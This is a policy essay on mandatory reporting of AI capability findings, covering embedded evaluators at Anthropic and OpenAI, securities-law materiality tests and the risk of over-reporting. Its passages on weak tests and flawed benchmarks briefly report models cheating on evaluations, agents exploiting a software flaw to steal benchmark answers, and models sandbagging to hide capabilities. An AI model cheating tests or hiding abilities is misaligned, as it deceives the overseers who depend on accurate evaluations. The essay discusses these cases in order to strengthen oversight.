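Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what it had to remove.

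Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an alarming finding. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

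UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer who finds an odd transcript can therefore apparently show it to someone who does not work for Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access, but unlike bank inspectors, METR's team doesn't work for a regulator, and the terms that Anthropic and the press have described don't require it to report findings to the government.

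Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and Accenture's independence is a further concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A legal duty to report would be particularly useful when an evaluator has a commercial reason to stay silent.

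### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The published details support him. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

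The limits on conversation matter most for capability findings. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, but its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer could not use this route to raise a finding without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff might discuss a surprising result on Slack before anyone writes it up.

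Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That seems reasonable for a pilot, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to let anyone in. But the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, such as whether models covertly work against their developer. An assessor might discover a new ability to attack networks, but the assessments are not mainly meant to find one.

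### Should outside evaluators have to report?

At both companies, some outside evaluators may publish what they find, but the terms described so far do not require any of them to tell a government. The White House accord under which the companies agreed to independent assessment is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers by requiring licensed verification organizations to report certain changes to the government within seven days.

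Publishing findings is a poor substitute for reporting them to the government. Apollo's two reports may appear months after its researchers first notice something. An evaluator who finds that a model can exploit an unpatched flaw should tell someone who can get the flaw fixed, and should not publish the details.

A duty for outside evaluators could follow the American rule for auditors, including its protection from lawsuits, and give the company a short period to report first. The law would also have to override any confidentiality agreement that prevented evaluators from reporting.

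If evaluators had to report, developers would probably show them less. Developers already choose which evaluators to admit and which models and staff they can see, and a developer that feared a compulsory report could leave its most capable unreleased model out of the next agreement. Legislators should therefore guarantee a minimum level of access before they impose the duty, or at least in the same law.

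## What makes a capability finding important enough to report?

A capability finding is important enough to report if it would noticeably change what a well-informed official believes AI models can do, even if the official would not act on that finding alone. American securities law has used a similar test for fifty years. The AI laws and bills use different wording, and some of it would let developers withhold findings that officials would want.

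### Three securities cases

A company must not mislead its investors about material facts, so American courts have often had to decide which facts are material. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted the rest, so the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the companies had left out facts about National's influence over TSC and the terms of the deal.

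A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this test was too easy to meet, and feared that managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". They instead required a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder in deciding how to vote. The fact must be one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed the vote.

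The companies had not mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board. But they had disclosed National's 34% stake and that its nominees held five of the ten seats, so the justices would not say that the chairmanship was obviously important. They added that leaving out the stake and the nominees would have been materially misleading whether or not National controlled TSC. Facts that strongly suggest a conclusion can therefore be material even while the conclusion is in doubt.

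In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this definition to an event that might never happen. Basic had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since 1976 and had publicly denied the talks three times. It argued that such talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court disagreed, holding that materiality depends on both the probability of the merger and its magnitude. It endorsed an earlier judge's view that news of a small company's sale becomes material sooner than news of lesser deals, because the sale in effect ends the company, even though many such talks fail. The Court suggested judging the probability by what senior people were doing, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers.

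Matrixx Initiatives, the defendant in the third case, sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had not disclosed reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2011 that withholding such reports can be securities fraud even if the number of cases is not statistically significant, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels, explains that medical experts and regulators often act on other evidence that a drug causes harm, so reasonable investors may too.

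The Matrixx ruling does not make every complaint material. As The New York Times reported, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the "mere existence" of reports is not enough, and that companies and courts must consider the reports' "source, content and context". In this case, three medical professionals and researchers had allegedly given Matrixx information about more than ten patients. The Court allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

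### When the reader is a government

For AI, the standard is what would matter to a reasonable official rather than a reasonable shareholder. A shareholder can only vote for or against a merger, but an official can repeat a test, question the developer or warn the makers of vulnerable software. Some of these steps take very little effort, so a finding can matter to an official long before it would justify delaying a release.

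Magnitude needs a bigger adjustment. In *Basic*, the justices measured it by the merger's significance to the company. A developer that did the same would report a coding improvement worth billions in sales but ignore a model's ability to help someone make a poison if that ability hardly affected revenue. An AI rule has to measure magnitude by the harm to strangers. In *TSC*, the justices wanted courts to resolve doubts in favour of shareholders, partly because management controlled what the shareholders read. That argument is even stronger for strangers, who will probably never hear about the finding and so can't sue over it.

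The "total mix" is harder to apply to AI developers. TSC could read its own statement to shareholders to see what they already knew, but an AI developer can't see its rivals' confidential reports or classified intelligence. It might therefore dismiss, in good faith, a modest result that an official could have combined with that information. The law should tell developers to compare a finding with public information and their own earlier reports, and not to guess what else the government knows.

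*Basic* also answers two likely excuses for not reporting. The first is that an early report would mislead people, since the result may come to nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a lower court's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Officials can also understand that a result is preliminary, although the comparison is imperfect because one nervous agency could hold up a release, whereas one nervous investor could not. The second excuse is secrecy, which the justices considered irrelevant to whether information is significant. If a finding would help terrorists, the developer should send it to a secure recipient, but the danger is no reason to class the finding as unimportant.

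Courts apply these tests years later with the evidence in front of them, while an AI developer might have seven days to decide. The justices warned that a rule treating one fact as always decisive will cover too much or too little. A regulator can reduce that problem by listing some findings that developers must always report and applying a general test to the rest.

### How much evidence the AI laws demand

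The state laws' most important materiality test is in the deception category of their incident definition, which requires that the model's conduct occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The word "demonstrates" suggests that the conduct itself must show the risk, so a good reason to investigate further would not be enough. The word "material" also appears twice more in the definition of catastrophic risk, which gives a developer's lawyers further grounds to doubt that a finding qualifies.

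The baseline for measuring an increase in risk is also unclear. An episode of deception usually reveals how dangerous a model already was rather than making it more dangerous. If the baseline is the actual risk on the previous day, the risk may not have increased. If the baseline is what the developer previously believed the risk to be, an unexpected failure counts as an increase, but an expected one may not.

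"Materially" could refer to a ratio or a difference. Suppose a developer thought the annual chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and an episode suggests it is 2 in 10,000. The estimated risk has doubled, but it has risen by only 0.01 percentage points. That increase means an extra 0.005 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill 50 people, and an extra 100 if it would kill a million. *Basic* would treat these two cases very differently. The state laws' phrase doesn't distinguish between them, because both death tolls are roughly at or above the laws' threshold for catastrophic harm.

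The AI Incident Reporting Act, the federal bill that covers some capabilities directly, has a lower standard for cyber findings. The U.S. House text covers capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" attacks on important software or infrastructure. The developer must know or reasonably believe that the model has the capability, but needs to think only that the capability could help attackers, on a scale or at a level of sophistication that "could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety. This "could" resembles the "might" that the justices rejected in *TSC*, but it applies only to the capability's possible effects.

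This division is sensible because an evaluator can find out what a model did in a test but knows little about who plans to attack a power company. The drawback is breadth, since almost any good coding model could accelerate some attacks. The developer would have to rely on the condition about serious risks to leave out trivial findings. The bill has no exception for capabilities the government already knows about, so a developer might have to report much the same thing for every new model.

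The bill's category for automated AI research is stricter. It requires evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability" to accelerate or automate that work, so a promising partial result might not be enough.

A model might complete 20 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, but never finish it. Under the bill's cyber wording, the developer should probably report this, because a skilled attacker could leave those 20 steps to the model and do the rest by hand. If the wording were "has demonstrated the ability" to carry out an attack, the developer could reasonably decide not to report it. Even without the state laws' deception requirement, the result would almost certainly not meet their standard of demonstrating materially increased catastrophic risk.

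The value of the result depends on the date, which none of these phrases reflects. At the start of 2026 the result would have been news, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. After Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack, an official would have learned very little from the result.

### Rival tests of importance

The simplest alternative is a fixed score, such as five successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack. Anyone can check it, and a developer can't argue about what "materially" means. But a manager who wants to avoid reporting can stop the test after four successes, and a flawed test produces an unreliable score. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. For example, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

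Cheating can inflate a model's benchmark score, but the skill used to cheat may matter more than the score. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to steal the benchmark's answers. A reporting rule based only on the score would not have covered the exploit.

A legislator could instead use the capability levels that developers set in their own safety frameworks. This would add little work, since developers already test for these levels, but many of them are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable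 condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their levels would be a poor guide to whether an engineer should report something discovered by chance.

The scores involve judgement and measure published commitments, so a company's practice may be better than its framework. But the study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. If reporting depended on these levels alone, a developer could avoid a report by changing its framework. A developer should have to report any finding that reaches one of its own levels, but findings below those levels should not be automatically exempt.

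Another test is uplift, or how much a model adds to what people can already do. It is the test closest to actual harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act already uses it for weapons, counting only help to people who would otherwise lack the capability. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model.

Detecting a small effect requires a large study. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, a study needs nearly 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A developer that waited for such a study could go months without reporting, and *Matrixx* is a good argument against waiting. If three experienced virologists see a model correct a novice's mistakes, that may already be worth reporting.

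Uplift also depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model with the best rival model, each can find only a small difference. But five successive models that each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth will together raise it by 61%. According to Stelling and colleagues, several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with what people can do without AI. Even then, uplift would be a poor test for a model that attacks by itself, because it may not be helping a person.

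Arnold and Llerena propose a more flexible test based on how likely the information is to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyber, or shows failures of safety or security. They would allow a broad test for short reports and keep narrower categories for more burdensome disclosures. They also expect some events to become less important once people understand them, so they want regulators to be able to revise the rules.

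This test is close to the total mix, and it deals best with results that stop being news. Its weakness is that a developer with a worrying result can claim to have expected it all along. A regulator could require teams to write down their predictions before major tests and report results that differ greatly from them. Some results also need reporting even if they were predictable. For example, everyone might expect a model to reach a dangerous level in a certain year, but officials would still need to know when it did.

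The best rule would probably combine two tests. A developer would always have to report that a model had reached one of the developer's own capability levels or a score chosen by the regulator. It would have to report any other finding if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official would think the finding, alone or together with the developer's other findings, significantly changed the picture of what models can do in the listed fields.

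### Why report before anyone needs to act

An action threshold depends on what the action costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a government could restrict a model for a month at a cost of $50 million, which would prevent $200 million of damage if the model had a dangerous capability. Restricting it is worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is above 50/200, or 25%. If the restriction would prevent $2 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 2.5%. This is the same balance of probability and magnitude as in *Basic*.

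A government should gather information at a much lower probability. Suppose a further test cost $1 million and would reliably show whether the model had the capability. If it did, the government would restrict the model and gain $150 million, so the test would be worth running at any probability above 1/150, or about 0.7%. But officials can't decide to run the test at these lower probabilities if the developer tells them about the capability only once it thinks the probability has passed 25%.

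Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends setting reporting thresholds below the level at which risks become unacceptable, with "a significant buffer". She was writing about a single AI project run by the government, but the argument applies at least as well to private developers, whose information has to go further to reach the government. She would also set the thresholds very conservatively while the science of evaluation is immature.

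The buffer should be large enough to cover progress between tests. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubled. Anthropic's framework used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. A developer that allows more growth between tests needs to report at a lower capability level, because its next model may pass the action threshold before anyone tests it.

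### The Astra case

OpenAI's Astra shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Critical is above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began giving selected customers access.

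If a law had required a report within seven days of the formal designation, the report would have been due on 8 September, five days after the rollout began. If "cannot rule out" had been enough to trigger the requirement, the report would have been due by 14 August, 20 days before the rollout. OpenAI's staff presumably had some of the evidence before 7 August, so a rule based on what they knew could have required a report even earlier.

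OpenAI made both statements publicly, so the government did not have to wait for a report. But another company might keep its doubts private until it made a formal decision. OpenAI also acted on its doubts by pausing some work. Like the board resolutions and instructions to bankers in *Basic*, the pause shows that senior people took the possibility seriously. A regulator could reasonably presume that a finding is important if it has led a developer to restrict or stop work on a model.

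"Cannot rule out" would be poor wording for a statute. It could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a developer that has hardly tested a model can rule out very little. A better rule would require a report if the developer could not rule out the capability after reasonable testing, or had specific evidence of it. A developer that had not done reasonable testing should have to report that.

If the AI Incident Reporting Act had been in force, it would probably have required a report about Astra before either date. The Act's cyber category does not depend on OpenAI's levels, and a model that reaches only High could well meet it. The drawback of such a low threshold is that there would be more reports to read.

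### How small findings add up

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain capability, and would act if it thought the chance was above 25%. How much a finding should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the finding is if the model has the capability than if it doesn't. A result that appears in 40% of tests on models with the capability and 10% of tests on models without it is four times as likely if the model has the capability. That result should raise the agency's estimate from 10% to about 31%, which is enough for it to act.

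A 10% chance that the capability exists means odds of 1 to 9. If a finding is four times as likely when the capability exists as when it doesn't, it raises the odds to 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, which is high enough that the agency should now act.

| What the agency receives | Combined strength of the evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10% |
| One strong finding | 4 | 31% |
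| One weak finding | 1.5 | 14% |
| Two weak findings | 2.25 | 20% |
| Three weak findings | 3.375 | 27% |

A single finding could raise the agency's estimate that the capability exists from 10% to 25% only if the finding were at least three times as likely with the capability as without it. A rule that required each report to justify action would therefore exclude all three weak findings, although together they justify it. If three developers had one finding each, none could tell from its own finding that action was justified. The justices in *TSC* considered the omitted facts both separately and together, and an AI rule should require the same for capability findings.

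The weak findings have to be independent, though. If three teams used the same simulated network and someone had accidentally left a password in it, their results might amount to one finding. At the extreme, the second and third results add nothing to the first, and the probability stays at 14%. Reports therefore need to describe the test environment and name any data or tools it shares with other tests.

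A finding's importance also depends on what the agency already believes. The strong finding raises a 10% estimate by 21 percentage points, to 31%, but it raises a 90% estimate by only about 7, to 97%. This is another reason to let regulators remove familiar findings from the list.

In practice nobody can measure the strength of evidence this precisely, and a law should not ask evaluators to calculate it. But they can sort findings roughly, so a developer could report strong findings immediately and put weak ones in a regular summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies anonymize and aggregate them. The summary should still list each finding separately, because an official who sees only a total can't tell which results are independent.

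### Failed tests and weak tests

A model's failure on a test can also be an important finding. Suppose that after the strong finding, the agency puts the probability that the model has the capability at 31%. A model with the capability would pass a second test 80% of the time, and a model without it would never pass. If the model fails this test, the probability falls to about 8%, and the agency may no longer need to act. A developer that reported the first result should have to report this failure too.

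If the second test would detect a real capability only 20% of the time, the model failing it lowers the probability only to about 26%, still above the action threshold. Both results would appear in a report as "the model failed", so the report also has to state how likely the test was to detect a real capability.

Many failures come from weak elicitation, meaning the test did not draw out the model's full ability. The testers may have made too few attempts, given the model poor tools or left its safeguards on. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures do not show that a patient attacker would fail.

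A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list it among the ways advanced capabilities could undermine risk management. Credible evidence of sandbagging should always be reportable, because it casts doubt on every earlier test the model failed. If better tools or prompts reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, the developer should report it as a new finding, even if the model has not changed and has been on sale for months.

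Developers should not have to file a separate report for every failed test. But when they report a success, they should have to include the failures, since one success in 50 attempts means something different from one in two. They should also have to disclose failures when they tell the government or the public that a model lacks a capability. Securities law similarly prohibits omitting material facts when the omission would make a statement misleading. For example, a developer that calls a model safe because it failed a test should disclose if the test allowed only ten attempts.

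### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose 95% of models with a dangerous capability pass such a test, but so do 90% of those without it. If an agency thought a model had a 10% chance of having the capability, a pass would raise that estimate only to about 10.5%. If every pass triggered a report, the agency would receive one for nearly every new model and learn almost nothing from it.

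A benchmark can also miss an important gain in capability, and this failure is easier to overlook. If a model completes The Last Ones in all ten attempts, its successor can't score higher, even if the successor needs a tenth of the time or can also defeat human defenders. The developer could then truthfully say that its benchmark results had not changed.

A rule based on scores should therefore require developers to tell the regulator when a benchmark is close to saturation, and to propose a harder one. Until the new test is ready, they could report changes in the money, time and human help a model needs to finish the old one. A fall from $10,000 to $100 in the cost of a complete attack would matter to an official even if the score stayed at ten out of ten.

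## Can too many reports bury the important ones?

Important reports can get buried if reports arrive faster than officials can sort them. A broad duty catches more important findings than a narrow one, but that helps only if the agency can pick them out from the rest. American banks file so many reports on cash transactions that law enforcement agencies never open most of them. AI developers file far fewer reports, and for now they are more likely to report too little than too much.

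### The arithmetic of a broad rule

Important findings are rare, and the specialists who can recognize them have limited time. Laws usually penalize a developer for failing to report but not for sending a pointless report, so a developer in doubt has good reason to report. Each pointless report then takes time that an official could have spent on an important one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff at all the frontier developers come across 5,000 capability findings a year, of which 20 matter, and the agency has time to study 200 reports.

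| Rule | Important findings reported | Other reports | Reports studied | Important findings studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, with reports picked at random | 19 | 1,992 | 200 | About 2 |
| Narrow | 14 | About 100 | All 114 | 14 |
| Broad, with triage | 19 | 1,992 | About 117 | About 17 |

Which rule is better depends on how well triage, or quick sorting before full study, filters out unimportant reports. In the last row, triage keeps 90% of the important reports and 5% of the others. If it kept 20% of the others instead, about 416 reports would remain. The agency would have to pick 200 of those at random to study, and only about 8 of them would be important. The broad and narrow rules do equally well when triage keeps about 11% of the unimportant reports.

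The limit of 200 reports depends partly on how many specialists the government hires. If a specialist needs 50 hours to study each report, which may include repeating the developer's test, 200 reports are about a year's work for six people, and all 2,011 would need about 56. At $250,000 each, 56 specialists would cost $14 million a year. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) estimated that a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports would cost $10–25 million a year. A government worried about catastrophe could afford that, but it would have more trouble finding 56 people who can judge a virology transcript and would choose a government job over one at an AI company.

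### The crying-wolf model

Economists call excessive reporting "crying wolf", after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught people to ignore him. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011; working paper 2006) presents the first formal model of it, which concerns banks that must report suspected money laundering.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is probably innocent. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it gets a signal that is right more often than not, then decides whether to pay again to file a report. The government sees whether there is a report and chooses how hard to investigate.

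Several assumptions produce the result:

- The bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent.
- A report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is.
- The government fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.
- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, so a court can't check whether its silence was reasonable.

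If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions or file reports. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only when the signal is suspicious, which is what the government wants. Above that range, it reports every transaction. The government then can't use the reports to tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones, so it prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has also paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

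A bank with a reassuring signal will still report a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting, *p* × *q* × *F*, is greater than *c*, the cost of a report. Here *p* is the remaining chance that the transaction is laundering, *q* is the chance that the government would discover it, and *F* is the fine. The upper limit on the fine is therefore *c* / (*p* × *q*), above which the bank reports everything.

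The same comparison works for an AI developer, again with invented numbers. Suppose a minor test result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving important, the regulator would find out half the time, and a report costs $2,000 in staff time. The developer saves money by staying silent unless the fine is above $4 million. California's maximum of $1 million is too low to make it report. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so the fine for three days of silence could be high enough. If an AI system could draft the report for $100, the developer would save money by reporting once the fine was above $200,000, and even California's fine could produce a flood of reports. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could have this effect by making reporting cheaper.

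The model also implies that fines for missed reports should fall as the harm from laundering rises. The government investigates serious harms harder, so it is more likely to discover a missed report, and a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive to report. Legislators alarmed by AI will be tempted to raise fines as the potential harm rises.

Fines can make a bank both monitor and report selectively only if monitoring is cheap enough compared with reporting. If 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring can cost at most about eight times as much as a report. A serious capability evaluation costs far more than that, so in the model, any fine large enough to make an AI developer test would also make it report everything. A law that relies on fines for failing to report can't easily get both thorough testing and selective reporting, which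 strengthens the case for a separate duty to test.

AI developers are less likely to over-report than the bank in Takáts's model. A developer can attach a transcript and explain how confident it is, and investigators can later check its logs to see what its staff knew. An agency that deals with only a few developers can also learn which ones send worthless reports.

### What happened at American banks

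American banks and other financial firms send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to file them rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. These trends fit the model, but they cover only a few years, and prosecutions also depend on which cases prosecutors choose to pursue.

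FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The best official figures on how these reports are used come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in 2025 began with a filing from a financial institution, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. But 88.6% of the investigations had at least one filing connected with the main suspect.

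Bank reports are evidently more useful for searching later than for early warning. An investigator who already has a suspect can search millions of old filings for the name, even if nobody read them when they arrived. An AI agency would get some of this benefit, since an official puzzled by one finding could look for similar ones. But it mainly needs early warning, because a report found two years later won't help anyone patch software before an attack.

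Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes from these figures that the system doesn't work. The 275 in the title is a little low. If Anthony's estimate of 2,631 IRS investigations is right, 275 began with a suspicious activity report, but about 308 began with a filing of some kind. The comparison is also unfair, because most of the 28.7 million filings are routine cash reports and the IRS is only one user. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool.

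FinCEN's evidence that users are satisfied is no stronger. In its 2025 survey, 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 2% to 10% of those asked answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022.

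Nobody knows what share of suspicious activity reports turn out to be important. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. An AI agency should record the outcome of every report from its first day, so that it can measure what share are important and tell developers what to stop sending.

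The data on cash reports is better. Banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of these reports from 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems, but even counting those, law enforcement looked at fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023.

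Pressure on banks doesn't always produce bad reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank makes its decisions, whereas the government in Takáts's model sees only that a report is missing. AI regulators could reasonably prefer inspections to larger fines.

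### Chemical companies

Chemical reports are a closer match for capability findings, since both involve technical evidence that only specialists can judge. EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review* counts 19,250 initial notices of substantial risk from January 1977 to November 2013. In the 1990s, 123 companies searched their files under an audit programme that capped their penalties, and they submitted about 10,500 of these notices, or about 85 each. The other notices averaged fewer than 240 a year, so the ordinary rule would have taken about 44 years to match the audit's total.

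The surge may have occurred because companies had been holding back a great deal that they should have reported. They may also have sent in anything doubtful, because a company that had reached its cap could add another study at no extra penalty. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and EPA's total doesn't separate the important notices from the trivial ones. An AI agency should hire more staff to read reports before it offers a similar amnesty.

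EPA has been able to manage the ordinary flow of notices. In fiscal years 2011 to 2013, it received an average of 332 initial notices and 270 follow-ups a year, and its staff screened every notice soon after it arrived. The screening is deliberately shallow. To choose cases for detailed study, staff look at the submitted data without considering what else EPA knows about the chemical. An AI agency might face roughly this volume of reports, but EPA doesn't report how many important notices its screening misses.

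In 2010, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked EPA to reconsider whether it needed preliminary laboratory results too weak to justify action. EPA kept the requirement to report them. It conceded that a single study is rarely enough to justify regulation, but argued that an early result can give it reason to delay or adjust a review already under way.

### Child abuse

Child abuse laws offer a test of extending a reporting duty to everybody. Some US states require all adults to report suspected abuse, while others require it only of certain professions, such as teachers and doctors. In *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (2017), Ho, Gross and Bettencourt compared the two groups of states and did not find a higher rate of confirmed physical abuse reports in those with a universal duty. States differ in other ways, including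 how they investigate, so this doesn't prove that universal duties are useless. But it is a good reason not to assume that requiring more people to report will uncover more abuse.

The risk of burying important reports is a further reason for most staff at an AI developer to report to a designated official rather than directly to the government. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) explains that the agency let chemical companies take over their employees' duty to report partly to minimize "duplicative or ill-considered notices".

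### Why breadth may still be right for AI

Few AI reports are known to have reached any government. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual anonymized summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, which may give the first official indication of how many there are. The number is likely to be small because the state laws set a high threshold of harm for reporting. It makes little sense to design a law around too many reports when the agency may be receiving almost none.

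A narrow rule also tends to miss the findings from which officials would learn the most. Legislators write narrow rules around dangers they already have in mind, so the important findings these rules miss, like the six in the invented example, will mostly be surprises. The Hugging Face breach was one such surprise, and the state laws may not have covered it. People triaging reports can also miss surprises if they look only for familiar dangers, but the reports still exist and somebody can find them later.

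Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They argue that wide coverage matters most when information is spread among many people. Reports about pesticide injuries, for example, come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and hospitals, among others. Information about AI incidents may be equally scattered once millions of people use a model, but a few companies hold the capability findings about unreleased models. A duty to report those findings should therefore cover many kinds of finding but require few organizations to file.

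Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its mistakes and punish those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. This suggests splitting the duty. Developers could be fined for withholding findings in a few serious categories and be free to report anything else without risk. Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary hub in 2024 that would have worked like the second part and expressly included dangerous capabilities. A voluntary hub would probably not be enough alone, because developers have little reason to volunteer embarrassing results.

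### A duty that rewards not testing

A developer can avoid reporting a capability by never looking for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a new biology test has a 10% chance of revealing something reportable, and expects a report to bring questions and delays that cost $5 million. The duty to report then adds $500,000 to the test's expected cost, and a manager short of time might easily drop the test.

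The problem is worst when the duty to report begins only with a risk assessment, an approach Arnold and Llerena warn against. It also arises when the duty begins once a company "discovers" or "knows" something. In Takáts's model, ignorance doesn't protect the bank, because the government fines it for unreported laundering whether or not it monitored the transaction.

Making the rule narrower helps a little, because fewer test results become reportable, but it also lets developers see exactly which tests to avoid. Making a report less costly to the developer helps more. If officials normally answered a first report with a short call and did not delay the release, the cost of a report might fall from $5 million to $50,000, and the duty would add only $5,000 to the cost of the test.

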